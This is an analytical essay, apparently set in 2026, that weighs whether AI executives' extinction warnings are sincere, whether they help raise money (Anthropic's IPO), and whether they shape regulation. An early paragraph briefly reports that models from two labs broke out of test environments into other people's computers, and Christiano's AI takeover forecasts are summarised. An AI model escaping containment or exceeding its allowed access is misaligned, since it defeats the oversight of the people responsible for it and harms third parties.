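Other critics questioned Coxon and Hubinger's judgment but not their honesty. *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) reproduces a reply in which the political scientist Ian Bremmer expressed surprise that Coxon could be so definite "after six weeks on the job". Bremmer may have meant Coxon's time at Anthropic, because Coxon had worked in the industry for much longer. Willison (2026) reports that the software engineer Bryan Cantrill recalled causing a needless panic among less technical friends when he was young. Cantrill thought the AI researchers were doing the same to the public, and that they became vague whenever anyone asked how AI would kill people. *Please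 stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (Gold, 2026) objects to the 10% figure. Most people who hear it from the head of alignment science will assume that an expert has calculated it, but nobody has ever observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one.

Gold's objection is good, and it applies equally to anyone who puts the risk at zero. But it does not mean Hubinger should have kept quiet. If he thinks there is a serious chance that his employer's product will kill everyone, the public would presumably rather know, and he could have told them without the false precision.

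What Hubinger and Coxon said is hard to explain as marketing. In Gebru's account, the warning contains a promise that AI will be safe if the right people control it. Hubinger said that the supposed right people don't know how to make it safe, and Coxon said they were not acting responsibly. Calling a product immensely powerful could help sell it, but it is hard to see how admitting to having no plan would. Newport makes a sharper complaint in *Dear AI Companies*, where he accuses the companies of "doom trolling" and argues that those who believe their own warnings should stop building, while those who don't are being cynical. Coxon did stop. Hubinger's defense is the trap that Stanciuc describes, which justifies continuing only if stopping alone really would make matters worse, a convenient belief for anyone who works at a laboratory.

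Defenders of the warnings had argued that they were sincere because rival companies would have copied such a profitable tactic, and had not. Amodei then said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", and on 12 September he published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. *The men building AI want us to fear it* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026) recounts that Altman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with him within days. They may all have become more frightened, since OpenAI and Anthropic had both admitted that summer that their models had broken out of test environments and into other people's computers. They may also have noticed that they could agree with an essay without giving anything up. Either way, the argument no longer holds for the leading companies.

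### Christiano in Toronto

Christiano's warning two months later is harder to classify, because he is both an outsider and an insider. He runs a nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, and used to head safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. In the week of Coxon's resignation, he joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee.

*'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that Hinton chose Christiano to give the 2026 Hinton Lectures, three evening talks in Toronto, and that both men used the event to warn about AI. Christiano opened the first lecture with the point he considered most important, that the world faces "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. By a takeover he meant that AI systems with their own goals would be in charge, and that a US president who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably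 likely that many people would die. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible.

A week later, Christiano said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%. According to Patel's summary in *Paul Christiano* (2026), he wants the laboratories to stop improving their algorithms until they can keep them from being stolen. Otherwise, Christiano argued, a company that slowed down for safety would be overtaken by whoever had taken its methods. He said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, and that fixing this might take six to twelve months. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, notes that Christiano was speaking as a private citizen and admitted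 that few people share his view.

Christiano told the public that OpenAI's security was poor and that the company should suspend its central work for months, which no shareholder would welcome. He also gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if the industry doesn't slow down. A suspicious listener could point to that forecast, because investors would welcome it from a member of OpenAI's board. His seat on the safety committee also gives him an interest in being listened to, but criticizing the company's security and calling for a pause would be a strange way to help it sell AI.

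### What a speaker's motive is worth as evidence

How much should any of this change a listener's mind about the danger itself? Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives a way of thinking about it. A listener starts with a prior, the probability they gave the claim before hearing the evidence. They then ask how likely they would be to hear this evidence if the claim were true, and how likely if it were false. Only the comparison between those two likelihoods matters:

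P(real | warning) = P(real) × P(warning | real) ÷ [P(real) × P(warning | real) + P(unreal) × P(warning | unreal)]

In an invented example, a listener starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that some technology is seriously dangerous, so the danger is real in 100 of 1,000 possible worlds. An executive who profits from alarm might give a warning in 60% of the dangerous worlds and 50% of the safe ones. An engineer who has to give up her job and savings to speak might warn less often, in 30% of the dangerous worlds and only 3% of the safe ones.

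| | Warning that pays the speaker | Warning that costs the speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings in the 100 dangerous worlds | 60 | 30 |
| Warnings in the 900 safe worlds | 450 | 27 |
| Share of warnings that are correct | 60 of 510, about 12% | 30 of 57, about 53% |

The executive's warning has raised the listener's estimate from 10% to about 12%, which hardly makes it worth listening to, while the engineer's has raised it from 10% to more than 50%. Critics of the companies are therefore right that a financial motive makes a warning weak evidence. But the executive's warning did not lower the estimate below 10%. Learning that someone is paid to raise the alarm is a reason to ignore the warning, which leaves the listener with whatever they had reason to believe before hearing it.

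The engineer's 3% is questionable because it assumes that people hardly ever make such a sacrifice over a danger that doesn't exist. That assumption is fair only if anyone who gives a false warning must be lying. She could instead be sincere and mistaken if she belongs to a community whose members have spent years persuading one another that disaster is coming, as Gebru and Torres say of many people in AI safety. Suppose such people would resign in 20% of the safe worlds. The engineer's warning is then correct in 30 cases out of 210, about 14%, which is scarcely better than the executive's. The dispute over what Coxon's resignation proves is therefore about how often people like him would resign if there were no danger. His lost shares can't settle that dispute, but knowing whether he saw something at work that an equally worried outsider would not have known could.

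Two independent engineers would raise the figure from 53% to more than 90%, but the second would add much less if she resigned because the first had persuaded her, or because they had both read the same books. Hubinger, for example, was agreeing with a colleague, and Christiano worked with Amodei on safety at OpenAI in 2017. Reassurances from people with a financial interest in giving them should also be discounted. Huang would probably have compared AI to a microwave whether or not it was dangerous, so his reassurance should persuade a listener about as little as an executive's alarm.

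Philosophers call rejecting a claim because of its origin the genetic fallacy. Yudkowsky and Soares accuse their critics of roughly this when they write that the schemes of executives "don't bear on the facts about how smart machines would behave". They are right about that, but a listener who can't judge the technical arguments has to decide whom to trust, and for that listener the origin of a warning is relevant evidence. The fallacy is to go further than that evidence allows and conclude that the warning is false because the speaker would have given it anyway. Someone who can follow the arguments about how models behave should rely on those, and then the speaker's shares, sacrifices and friends no longer matter much.

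### Self-serving and correct

Samrat X and Sharma describe the public as split after Coxon's thread between people who thought AI might kill everyone, people who thought Amodei, Altman and Musk were fooling everyone, and people who didn't know. They propose a fourth camp of people who suspect that the first two are both right. A warning can be both an advertisement and correct, just as a locksmith who tells a customer that her back door is easy to force may be right about the door and also hoping to sell her a lock.

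People in this position have to separate the danger from the executives' suggestion that they should manage it. Coxon does this in his thread, where he agrees with Amodei that superintelligence could kill everyone, and with Gebru that a handful of private companies should not be deciding what happens to the rest of humanity. Newport made a similar separation when he accepted that the companies' staff believe their story but still thought it was wrong.

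## Whether extinction warnings help AI companies raise money and sell products

A speaker can be sincere about a warning and still profit from it, so the evidence about sincerity doesn't test whether warnings help companies raise money or sell products. Critics are confident that they do. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, argues that predictions of disaster "generate press and impress potential investors". In June 2026 Anthropic published a post suggesting that slower AI development would probably be good, and Bode, in *Selling You The End Of The World*, called the resulting coverage "a lot of free marketing" ahead of the share offerings. Nobody disputes the coverage, but it is harder to show that anyone invested or bought more because of it.

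### How a warning could bring in money

Serazio offers the simplest explanation: the warnings make AI sound powerful. He argues that the most valuable companies in history have to look as if they are selling the most powerful technology in history, and an ability to end civilisation gives that impression. "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails," he writes. He thinks the warnings help to sell AI whether or not anyone intends them to, so Coxon's lost shares don't count against his argument.

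Some warnings are better advertisements for a model than others. A warning that terrorists could use a model to design a virus implies to customers that the model has learned a lot of biology. But if the warning is that a model may stop obeying its makers, it describes a defect that a manager choosing software to answer the company's email doesn't want. A defence ministry that heard the same warning might still conclude that the company was close to something the ministry could not ignore.

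Serazio studied more than seventy commercials for AI and found themes of entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. Advertisers have also suggested that viewers let AI organise a book club, write a child's fan letter or handle a eulogy. A company that thought fear sold subscriptions could run frightening ads. Bode would presumably reply that it doesn't need to, because journalists spread the frightening claims for free. Still, the companies' choice of ads is modest evidence that they expect consumers to respond to offers of practical help rather than to warnings of extinction.

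Investors may be more susceptible to the fear of missing out. Wang (2026), in *Anthropic IPO stands alone as AI market jitters sideline others*, reports that many large investors saw Anthropic as one of the few ways to own part of a technology they could not ignore. That fear doesn't depend on AI being dangerous. A warning would add to it only by persuading investors that AI will be more powerful, or arrive sooner, than they had thought.

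An investor can believe in a 10% chance of extinction and still buy shares in AI companies. If everyone dies, the shares will be worthless, but so will any alternative, such as government bonds or a house. Purely selfish investors therefore compare investments only across the futures in which people survive. A warning raises the price they will pay if it leads them to expect AI to earn more in those futures, and otherwise it hardly affects their choice. So investors who don't react to a warning may still believe it, and those who buy after one may be attracted by the expected earnings rather than the fear.

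The evidence is best for recruitment, because an executive has described how it works. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many people joined Anthropic because it was known for some responsible practice. He asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down what that practice was. He says those companies almost always take more interest in it afterward, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He calls this a "race to the top" and argues that it works best when Anthropic is the leading company.

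Amodei is praising his own strategy, and he is talking about responsible practices, not warnings. But nobody would choose an employer for its care with a technology they thought harmless, so the warnings make those practices attractive to recruits. Skilled researchers are scarce, and a mission can attract people whom money alone would not. Those people can also leave when they think the company has betrayed the mission, as Coxon did.

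### What promises of AGI have raised

Documents written for investors contain many promises. In a 2023 pitch that TechCrunch obtained, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would get too far ahead for anyone to catch up, which plainly appealed to the fear of missing out. OpenAI advised its investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation", since it was difficult to know what role money would play after AGI. This cautioned investors about returns, but it also showed how much change the company expected to bring about.

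Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's technology only until OpenAI achieved AGI, so the vagueness of the term was a commercial problem. The Information reported in December 2024 that the two companies had agreed to define AGI by profit. OpenAI would achieve it once its systems could generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. Under a revised agreement in October 2025, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, including models developed after AGI.

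The profit definition supports critics who think AGI is at least as much a financial idea as a scientific one. But it isn't evidence about extinction warnings, because a system could have met the definition by selling enough advertising, without endangering anyone.

By 2026 rapid sales growth also gave investors a more ordinary reason to be interested. Anthropic's filing for a share offering called the spread of AI "one of the largest opportunities in history", according to CBS News' *Anthropic files for IPO as it competes for AI dominance* (2026). It also reported revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of the year, more than thirteen times the $1.2 billion reported for the same period of 2025. Growth like that can attract investors who have never thought about AGI.

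Scherer, in *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse*, blames promises of transformation for a dangerous bubble. He expects large technology companies to spend $650 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, up from $410 billion the year before, with a growing share of it borrowed. Many of the loans for data centres fall due within a few years, so a crash could follow even if AI transforms the economy, but more slowly than lenders assumed. He complains that critics of the industry repeat its forecasts. His main example is a report in which Senator Bernie Sanders warned that AI could replace up to 97 million jobs in ten years, relying on ChatGPT for the number.

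A forecast of lost jobs is a much more direct sales pitch than a forecast of extinction, because employers can use it to estimate how many salaries the software might save them. Scherer also criticises Sanders for talking about extinction, arguing that fears of job loss and extinction both assume an imminent revolution in AI. His case about the bubble depends on that assumption, which many investors share without expecting extinction.

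### Extinction in a prospectus

Anthropic published its S-1 filing on 26 October 2026. In it, the company tells investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. It also lists risks concerning the Pentagon and Amodei's reputation. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, ranks the filing's risk factors among the most extreme in the history of share offerings. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risks out of 335, or 28%. SpaceX, a rival that sold shares in June, devoted 38 of more than 250 pages to risks, about 15%.

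Those 93 pages are legal disclosure, not advertising. US law requires a company selling shares to disclose what could go wrong, and shareholders can sue if it hides something important. Lawyers therefore have good reason to list extinction whether or not anyone at the company believes in it, so the list is also poor evidence of sincerity. Most of the risks Ortutay describes involve lost business. For example, if the models improve faster than the safety measures, Anthropic might suffer accidents, government intervention and damage to its reputation. In an earlier draft, the company even conceded that its spending on safety might not pay off, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026).

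The founders' letter to prospective shareholders is more revealing, because the founders had much more freedom over what to put in it. They write that anything as powerful as AI "can be used for ill as well as good", and that they started Anthropic largely to "help the world realize AI's benefits and avoid its dangers". Ortutay observes that Anthropic presents the offering as a step towards reducing the risks. This is very close to the coded message Gebru hears in the warnings, that AI will be safe if the right people control it. The letter is good evidence that Anthropic uses the danger when it asks for money, but it doesn't show whether anyone paid more as a result. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Warns of “Catastrophic or Existential Risks To Humanity” Ahead of IPO* (2026) suggests that investors would have trouble weighing such risks at all.

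### Anthropic's price in the autumn of 2026

The most prominent warnings in years came within eleven weeks of the largest share offering in history. If warnings raise money, some effect might be visible in how investors valued Anthropic.

Yang's *Anthropic：高昂的计算成本是推动IPO的主因* (2026) reported in June that a private funding round had valued Anthropic at $965 billion, putting it ahead of OpenAI for the first time. By 14 September Anthropic was hoping for a valuation of $2 trillion, according to Randall's *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization* (2026). Wang reports that by late October rising interest rates had helped set off heavy selling of shares and bonds in AI companies such as CoreWeave, and investors were asking whether AI spending could last. AI shares fell sharply after the US midterm elections in early November, and prospective buyers were reconsidering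 what they would pay for Anthropic, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic retracts $69.3 bn IPO figures, says revised details to follow* (2026).

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June. The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and soon reached $114.99, which valued the company at more than $2 trillion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). They closed at just over $97, while US share indexes were at seven-month lows, as Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. The last two values in this table are calculated from those prices.

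| Date in 2026 | Value of Anthropic | Whose figure it was |
|---|---|---|
| Early June | $965 billion | Investors in the latest private round |
| 14 September | $2 trillion | The company's target |
| 22 October | Up to $1.5 trillion | Some investors |
| 10 November | $1.1–1.3 trillion | Prospective buyers, after the sell-off |
| 19 November, offer price | More than $1.4 trillion | Buyers in the offering |
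| 19 November, close | About $1.7 trillion | The stock market |

Anthropic was growing fast enough to explain the rise between June and September, so the rise doesn't show that fear sells. By Yang's account, the company's annual revenue rate was on course to reach $50 billion in June, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025. The $2 trillion target may also predate Coxon's resignation, which had happened only six days earlier.

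The fall in Anthropic's estimated value between September and November does not fit well with the theory that extinction warnings help AI companies raise money. Investors had heard Coxon, Hubinger and Amodei, and had then read 93 pages of risks, but they were discussing a much lower price. Interest rates and the wider fall in AI shares seem to have mattered more. Wang lists AI safety among the concerns weighing on the sector, which suggests that some investors saw the danger as a reason to pay less. The warnings may still have had a positive effect, but estimates of Anthropic's value changed by hundreds of billions of dollars for other reasons, and changes that large could easily hide it.

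The timing of the warnings does little to settle the question either. Yang reports that Anthropic's call in June for a slower pace came days after it had confidentially filed for the offering, and that some observers took the call for marketing. But Anthropic was raising money, or preparing to, from before that call until 19 November, so any warning it gave in those months would have come suspiciously close to a request for money.

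### An excuse not to sell shares

Anthropic completed its offering two weeks after Duran published Gebru's remark that the companies were using their rhetoric "as an excuse not to IPO", so she was wrong about that company. Its timetable had slipped, but not because of the September warnings, since Gulf Times' *Anthropic IPO launch said to shift towards mid-October* (2026) reported the change on 5 September, three days before Coxon resigned. After the uproar, Primack's *Anthropic IPO won't be slowed by safety uproar* (2026) cited several sources who said the company was still likely to list that year.

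Her remark fits OpenAI better. According to Yang, OpenAI planned in June to file within weeks and hoped to list as early as the autumn. By 14 September, Randall reports, Altman was calling a stock-market debut "ill-advised" while the industry's leaders were asking for a slowdown. On 22 October Wang described Anthropic as the only company left on a once-crowded autumn calendar of technology IPOs.

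OpenAI may well have had a financial reason to postpone its offering. Rising interest rates and volatile markets had made it harder to get a good price, and Wang names half a dozen other businesses in AI and its infrastructure that delayed or withdrew their offerings, including the data-centre operator Switch and the South Korean chip company Elice. Like those companies, OpenAI could have postponed without mentioning risks to humanity, though its executives might have preferred to give a nobler reason than market conditions.

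OpenAI's next decision about going public will be better evidence than its last one. If it goes public as soon as share prices recover, and superintelligence is no safer by then, Gebru's suspicion will look justified. The suspicion will be much harder to maintain if OpenAI gives up tens of billions of dollars by staying private through a strong market.

### Six weeks' delay and a 7% rise

Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the essay that followed Coxon's resignation, that Anthropic had tried to put "prudence over profit", and that informing the public about risks had brought accusations of hype. One week later, The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026) reported that the company was considering launching a model before its share offering to counter OpenAI's momentum after the release of GPT-6 Astra. Readers of the essay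 would hardly have expected this, although a company can slow its research and still release a model it has already trained.

Bode had said in June that Anthropic did not "really intend to take any meaningful pause". On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment. He called the delay "very substantial" in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

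The delay matters much less to the arrival of dangerous AI, because Anthropic's other research continues. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Amodei also announced an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Lifland expects this to achieve more. He estimates that if the company kept it up throughout the coming period of rapid progress, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

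Bode was wrong if a meaningful pause is one that hurts the company, but close to right if it has to make the public safer. A company that stops training for six weeks can lose part of its lead over its rivals even if the pause delays the danger by only days.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. For a company worth $1.4 trillion, that is nearly $100 billion. A critic could hardly ask for a better illustration of caution that pays, and it may be one, but economists would want to know what the shares would have done anyway. In an event study, they compare a share's return after some news with the return they would have expected from the movement of the whole market:

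abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here α is the share's usual drift and β is how strongly it tends to respond to the market. They estimate both from past prices. Suppose, for illustration, that α is zero, β is 1.5 and the market rose 2% that morning. The market would then account for three of the seven percentage points and the news for the other four.

Anthropic's shares had traded for only six days, far too few to estimate β. On the first day they were 34% above the offer price in the morning and 14% above it in the afternoon, so a 7% movement was not unusual. Nolan also describes rumours over the preceding weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. Some investors may have bought because of the rumour, and others because Amodei said that no safety or security incident had caused the delay. He also announced that more than 100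 additional employees were moving to safety and security work, and set out the laws he wanted. Nobody can say how much of the 7% each of these caused.

The order of events is a little more informative. If Anthropic's executives had planned the delay for purely commercial reasons and been confident it would impress investors, they would probably have announced it two weeks earlier, before they sold $81.3 billion of shares. They may not have decided on it by then, however.

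### What would count against the commercial claim

The claim that warnings raise money is too easy to defend if its supporters count a rise in the share price as confirmation and blame a fall on a weak market. They should make a prediction beforehand, for example that a company's shares will repeatedly do better than those of similar companies after its executives warn of extinction. One opening price is not enough to test this, but Anthropic now has a daily share price, so researchers will be able to check.

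Nvidia became far more valuable than Anthropic while Nvidia's chief executive was comparing AI to a microwave, so a company can raise a lot of money without frightening anyone. This doesn't show whether fear helps a company like Anthropic, which sells models rather than chips and has built its reputation on being careful.

Researchers could test this cheaply by showing the same description of an AI product to two randomly chosen groups of business customers or investors, adding an extinction warning for one group, and asking everyone what they would pay. They could test warnings about misuse and loss of control separately, since Serazio's argument should work much better for misuse. If the warnings made no difference or lowered the amount people would pay, that would be evidence against his mechanism. Neither Bode nor Scherer cites such an experiment. Their arguments rest on executives' incentives,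 which are a good basis for suspicion but cannot show how buyers respond.

Internal documents could provide better evidence than share prices. Marketing plans would show whether sales staff raise the subject of extinction with customers or avoid it. Hubinger's post would be a good place to start, because Anthropic's managers know whether it was planned. If documents showed that they arranged it, or thanked him for helping the share offering, Gebru would have the direct evidence she now lacks. If they showed that managers spent that evening trying to reassure investors, the post was not a sales technique, regardless of its later effect on the share price.

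## Whether the warnings shape regulation in the companies' favour

Companies can gain from a warning without selling anything, if it leads legislators to write rules that suit them. Gebru calls this regulatory capture. In 1971 the economist George Stigler described its classic form, in which established firms welcome strict rules because they keep newcomers out. Wei, Ezell and colleagues use a broader definition in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, where a policy counts as capture only if it goes against the public interest and results from the industry's influence on policymakers. By that definition, neither a bad law that no company wanted nor a good law that companies helped to write is capture.

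### How a rule can serve the firms it binds

A licence keeps rivals out because much of its cost is the same for every company. Suppose a licence to train large models costs $10 million a year in tests, lawyers and paperwork. A company with $10 billion in revenue would spend a thousandth of it on the licence, while a start-up with $20 million would spend half. Tablet's *Cyborgs Go to Washington* predicts a short list of "responsible" suppliers and a guaranteed oligopoly for Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Bode thinks executives want rules that disadvantage smaller and foreign competitors. According to LaChance (2026), in *Mollie Hemingway*, the conservative journalist Mollie Hemingway also attributes the alarm to regulatory capture. If they are right, the leading companies are likely to keep asking for licences once legislators start drafting the rules, and the cost is likely to fall most heavily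 on smaller firms.

Self-regulation works in the opposite way, because companies promise to test and police themselves and legislators then decide that a law is unnecessary. To show that this has happened, a critic would need evidence that legislators were ready to act and held back because of the promises.

Companies might also prefer a law about future systems to one about the systems they sell now. They can easily promise that a system that doesn't exist yet will not cause a catastrophe, and in the meantime biased hiring software stays on the market. Evidence for this would be a rule on present systems that legislators dropped or weakened while they worked on one for future systems. Passing both kinds of rule together would count against it.

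In early 2024 Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts, none of whom worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. Most did not think the industry had captured US policy yet. Most of those who worried about capture expected it to produce weak rules or none, which is closer to Gebru's fear than to Stigler's model. In 15 of the interviews, experts mentioned agenda-setting, or influencing which problems policymakers consider. If warnings of extinction help companies capture policy, they would do so through agenda-setting. But the experts named 14 different goals for AI regulation, so they would often disagree about whether a given law was against the public interest.

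### Altman in Washington and Europe

On 16 May 2023 Altman told a Senate subcommittee that he would "form a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". The agency could revoke licences, and independent auditors would check that companies met its safety standards. Christina Montgomery of IBM, testifying beside him, wanted "precision regulation" of particular uses and no rules for the technology itself, so the industry was divided from the first hearing.

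Altman's 2023 licensing proposal is the best evidence, though imperfect, for the classic form of capture. He asked senators to spare smaller companies, open-source models and researchers, and a licence for only the largest projects would have bound Google as much as OpenAI. It could still have protected both of them from a start-up that wanted to grow. But in May 2025 he told another Senate committee that it would be "disastrous" to make companies get government approval before releasing powerful AI. OpenAI was far richer by then and could have afforded a licence more easily, so if his aim had been to keep rivals out, he would have had more reason to support licensing than in 2023.

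OpenAI had been asking for lighter rules in Europe all along. In a September 2022 paper for European officials, which Time magazine later obtained, the company argued that "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system", although customers could use it for risky purposes. Gebru had heard about very similar lobbying when she complained that customers would be left liable. An interviewee from a European think tank also told Wei and colleagues about attempts to move obligations from the developers of general models to the businesses that deploy them. A week after asking senators for a licensing requirement, Altman said in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in the European Union if it could not comply with the AI Act. He withdrew the remark within days.

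Altman's two positions are not strictly contradictory, because GPT-3 was a weak model and he was afraid of later ones. They do show that he was more enthusiastic about a law nobody had drafted than about one legislators were about to pass. However, OpenAI wrote its paper to persuade officials to classify its product as low-risk, and warning them about extinction would not have helped.

Kayser-Bril, who writes for the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch, thinks the warnings helped the companies in Europe. European Commission documents from 2021 did not list the collapse of society among the risks of AI. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, repeated the words of the extinction statement in a speech and, seconds later, praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. A few months after that, by his account, she pushed to weaken much of the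 AI Act. He supposes that the executives saw how well the story worked and kept telling it, and doubts that they agreed on this strategy at a secret meeting.

The law that Europe adopted in 2024 is hard to reconcile with his account. The Commission's 2021 draft had no specific duties for the makers of general-purpose models. Legislators added duties for companies like OpenAI, with extra ones for the makers of the most powerful models, during the year in which extinction became a respectable subject in Brussels. They also kept the rules on discrimination, and the final law covers present uses such as hiring software. The Commission did propose delaying the rules on high-risk uses, but not until November 2025, more than two years after von der Leyen's speech, and it said the delay would help European competitiveness.

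### What senators heard

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied the subcommittee's six "Oversight of AI" hearings, which began with Altman's testimony. The hearings took place in 2023 and 2024 and included 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Leach classified the witnesses by the interests they represented, sorted their statements into themes, and wrote memos on the ideas about AI that witnesses and senators seemed to share.

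She found three such ideas. The first was that AI will bring enormous benefits. Altman said OpenAI's tools might one day help with climate change and cancer, but admitted that they could not yet. At the next hearing, the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" and left out the caveat. The second was that nobody can stop AI. Blumenthal said of the proposed pause, "I don't think it's going to happen." The third was that AI is a contest in which American companies defend American values against China, and several participants concluded that the government should regulate lightly.

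Extinction is not one of the three. Leach argues that the promised benefits made present harms look acceptable, so hope had the effect that Gebru attributes to fear. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar result with a broader classification of the ways companies influence AI rules. The most common justifications it found were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest requires less of it. Birhane and colleagues are not lenient towards the industry, since they consider capture an emergency. Their findings suggest that companies resist regulation with arguments any industry might use, and that Jensen Huang can use them as easily as Altman.

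Leach's study has weaknesses. She was looking for industry framings, and she gives typical quotations but no counts, so we can't tell from her study how often anyone mentioned extinction. She describes the witnesses as overwhelmingly from the technology industry, but her appendix places only eight of the 21 simply in that category. Gebru's former colleague Mitchell has a mixed label, as do Marcus and Bengio. Leach also describes senators as taking up the industry's ideas, but in one of her examples the senator spoke first. She quotes an Nvidia executive who said that the AI genie was out of the bottle, and then Senator Cory Booker, who had used the same image two hearings earlier.

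She is also too hard on Blumenthal when she claims that he was unwilling to consider limiting the companies' power. In September 2023 he and the Republican senator Josh Hawley published a plan for an independent body that would license advanced AI. Congress did not enact it. That outcome is consistent with the companies wanting no law at all, but a critic who believes they wanted licences has to explain why they let the opportunity pass.

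### Two California bills

The companies faced a test in California, where state senator Scott Wiener introduced a bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued them if a model caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety helped to write the bill, according to *The Tech Industry is the Biggest Blocker to Meaningful AI Safety Regulations*. A year earlier, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had signed the center's statement on extinction.

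In mid-August, The Nation (2024) found that none of the major AI companies supported the bill. Google and Meta opposed it with unusual force, and OpenAI soon joined them, arguing that the federal government should make such rules. Anthropic asked for changes and got many of them. Legislators dropped a planned new agency and most of the state's power to sue over careless safety practices before a catastrophe had happened. Amodei then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk, whose company xAI would have had to comply with the bill, also supported it publicly. Some people who worry about AI safety still blame Anthropic for the changes, while its defenders say it was trying to turn a doomed bill into one that could pass.

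Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest models and applied whether or not they were being used for something risky. In the previous 30 days he had signed 17 other bills on generative AI, several about deepfakes. California therefore got laws about present harms but none about catastrophe, the reverse of what we would expect if talk of future harms were crowding out rules on present ones.

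Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed Wiener's milder SB 53. Developers of the most powerful models must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk, report serious incidents to the state and refrain from punishing whistleblowers. A violation can cost up to $1 million, but the law creates no new liability for a catastrophe. Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before he signed it. OpenAI had asked Newsom to count a company as compliant if it had signed Europe's code of practice or an agreement with a federal testing centre. A company could leave such an agreement at any time, and the centre had no enforcement powers. The request is as clear an example as any on record of a company trying to replace a law with a voluntary arrangement.

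SB 53 did suit Anthropic, which was already publishing the kind of plans it requires. A company can look responsible with little extra effort when a law makes its competitors do what it already does, and the law also removes any advantage they had from doing less. But SB 53's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including Google, Meta and OpenAI. Start-ups are exempt from those duties, so the law can't have been meant to keep out small rivals.

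### State laws and campaign money

In March 2025 OpenAI asked the Trump administration to give AI companies relief from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. It justified this largely by citing competition with China. Google also wanted federal rules to override state ones. Amodei opposed the ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws that Cruz championed, calling it "far too blunt an instrument" in the New York Times. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

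The companies and their executives have also spent money on opposite sides. Leading the Future, a political group launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, supports candidates who want light national rules and opposes those who sponsor strict state ones. Its main backers include Andreessen's investment firm and Brockman, who gave his own money, so his donation does not establish OpenAI's position. Meta has put tens of millions of dollars into groups of its own. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour safeguards on AI.

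| Company | SB 1047 in 2024 | State AI laws since 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Asked for changes, then gave qualified support | Endorsed SB 53 and opposed the ten-year ban on state enforcement |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Asked for federal relief from state laws |
| Google | Opposed | Asked for federal rules to override state ones |
| Meta | Opposed | Funds groups that oppose strict state rules |
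| xAI | Supported, through Musk | Sued California over a law on disclosing training data |

A company's warnings about AI don't reliably predict how it lobbies. Meta's leaders have mostly dismissed the danger and OpenAI's Sam Altman has described it vividly, yet both companies opposed SB 1047. The two leaders who supported the bill, Amodei and Musk, had also warned of extinction, as we would expect if they meant it. But Musk was also suing OpenAI and trying to catch up with it, so he had other reasons to welcome a burden on the company.

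### Six days in September 2026

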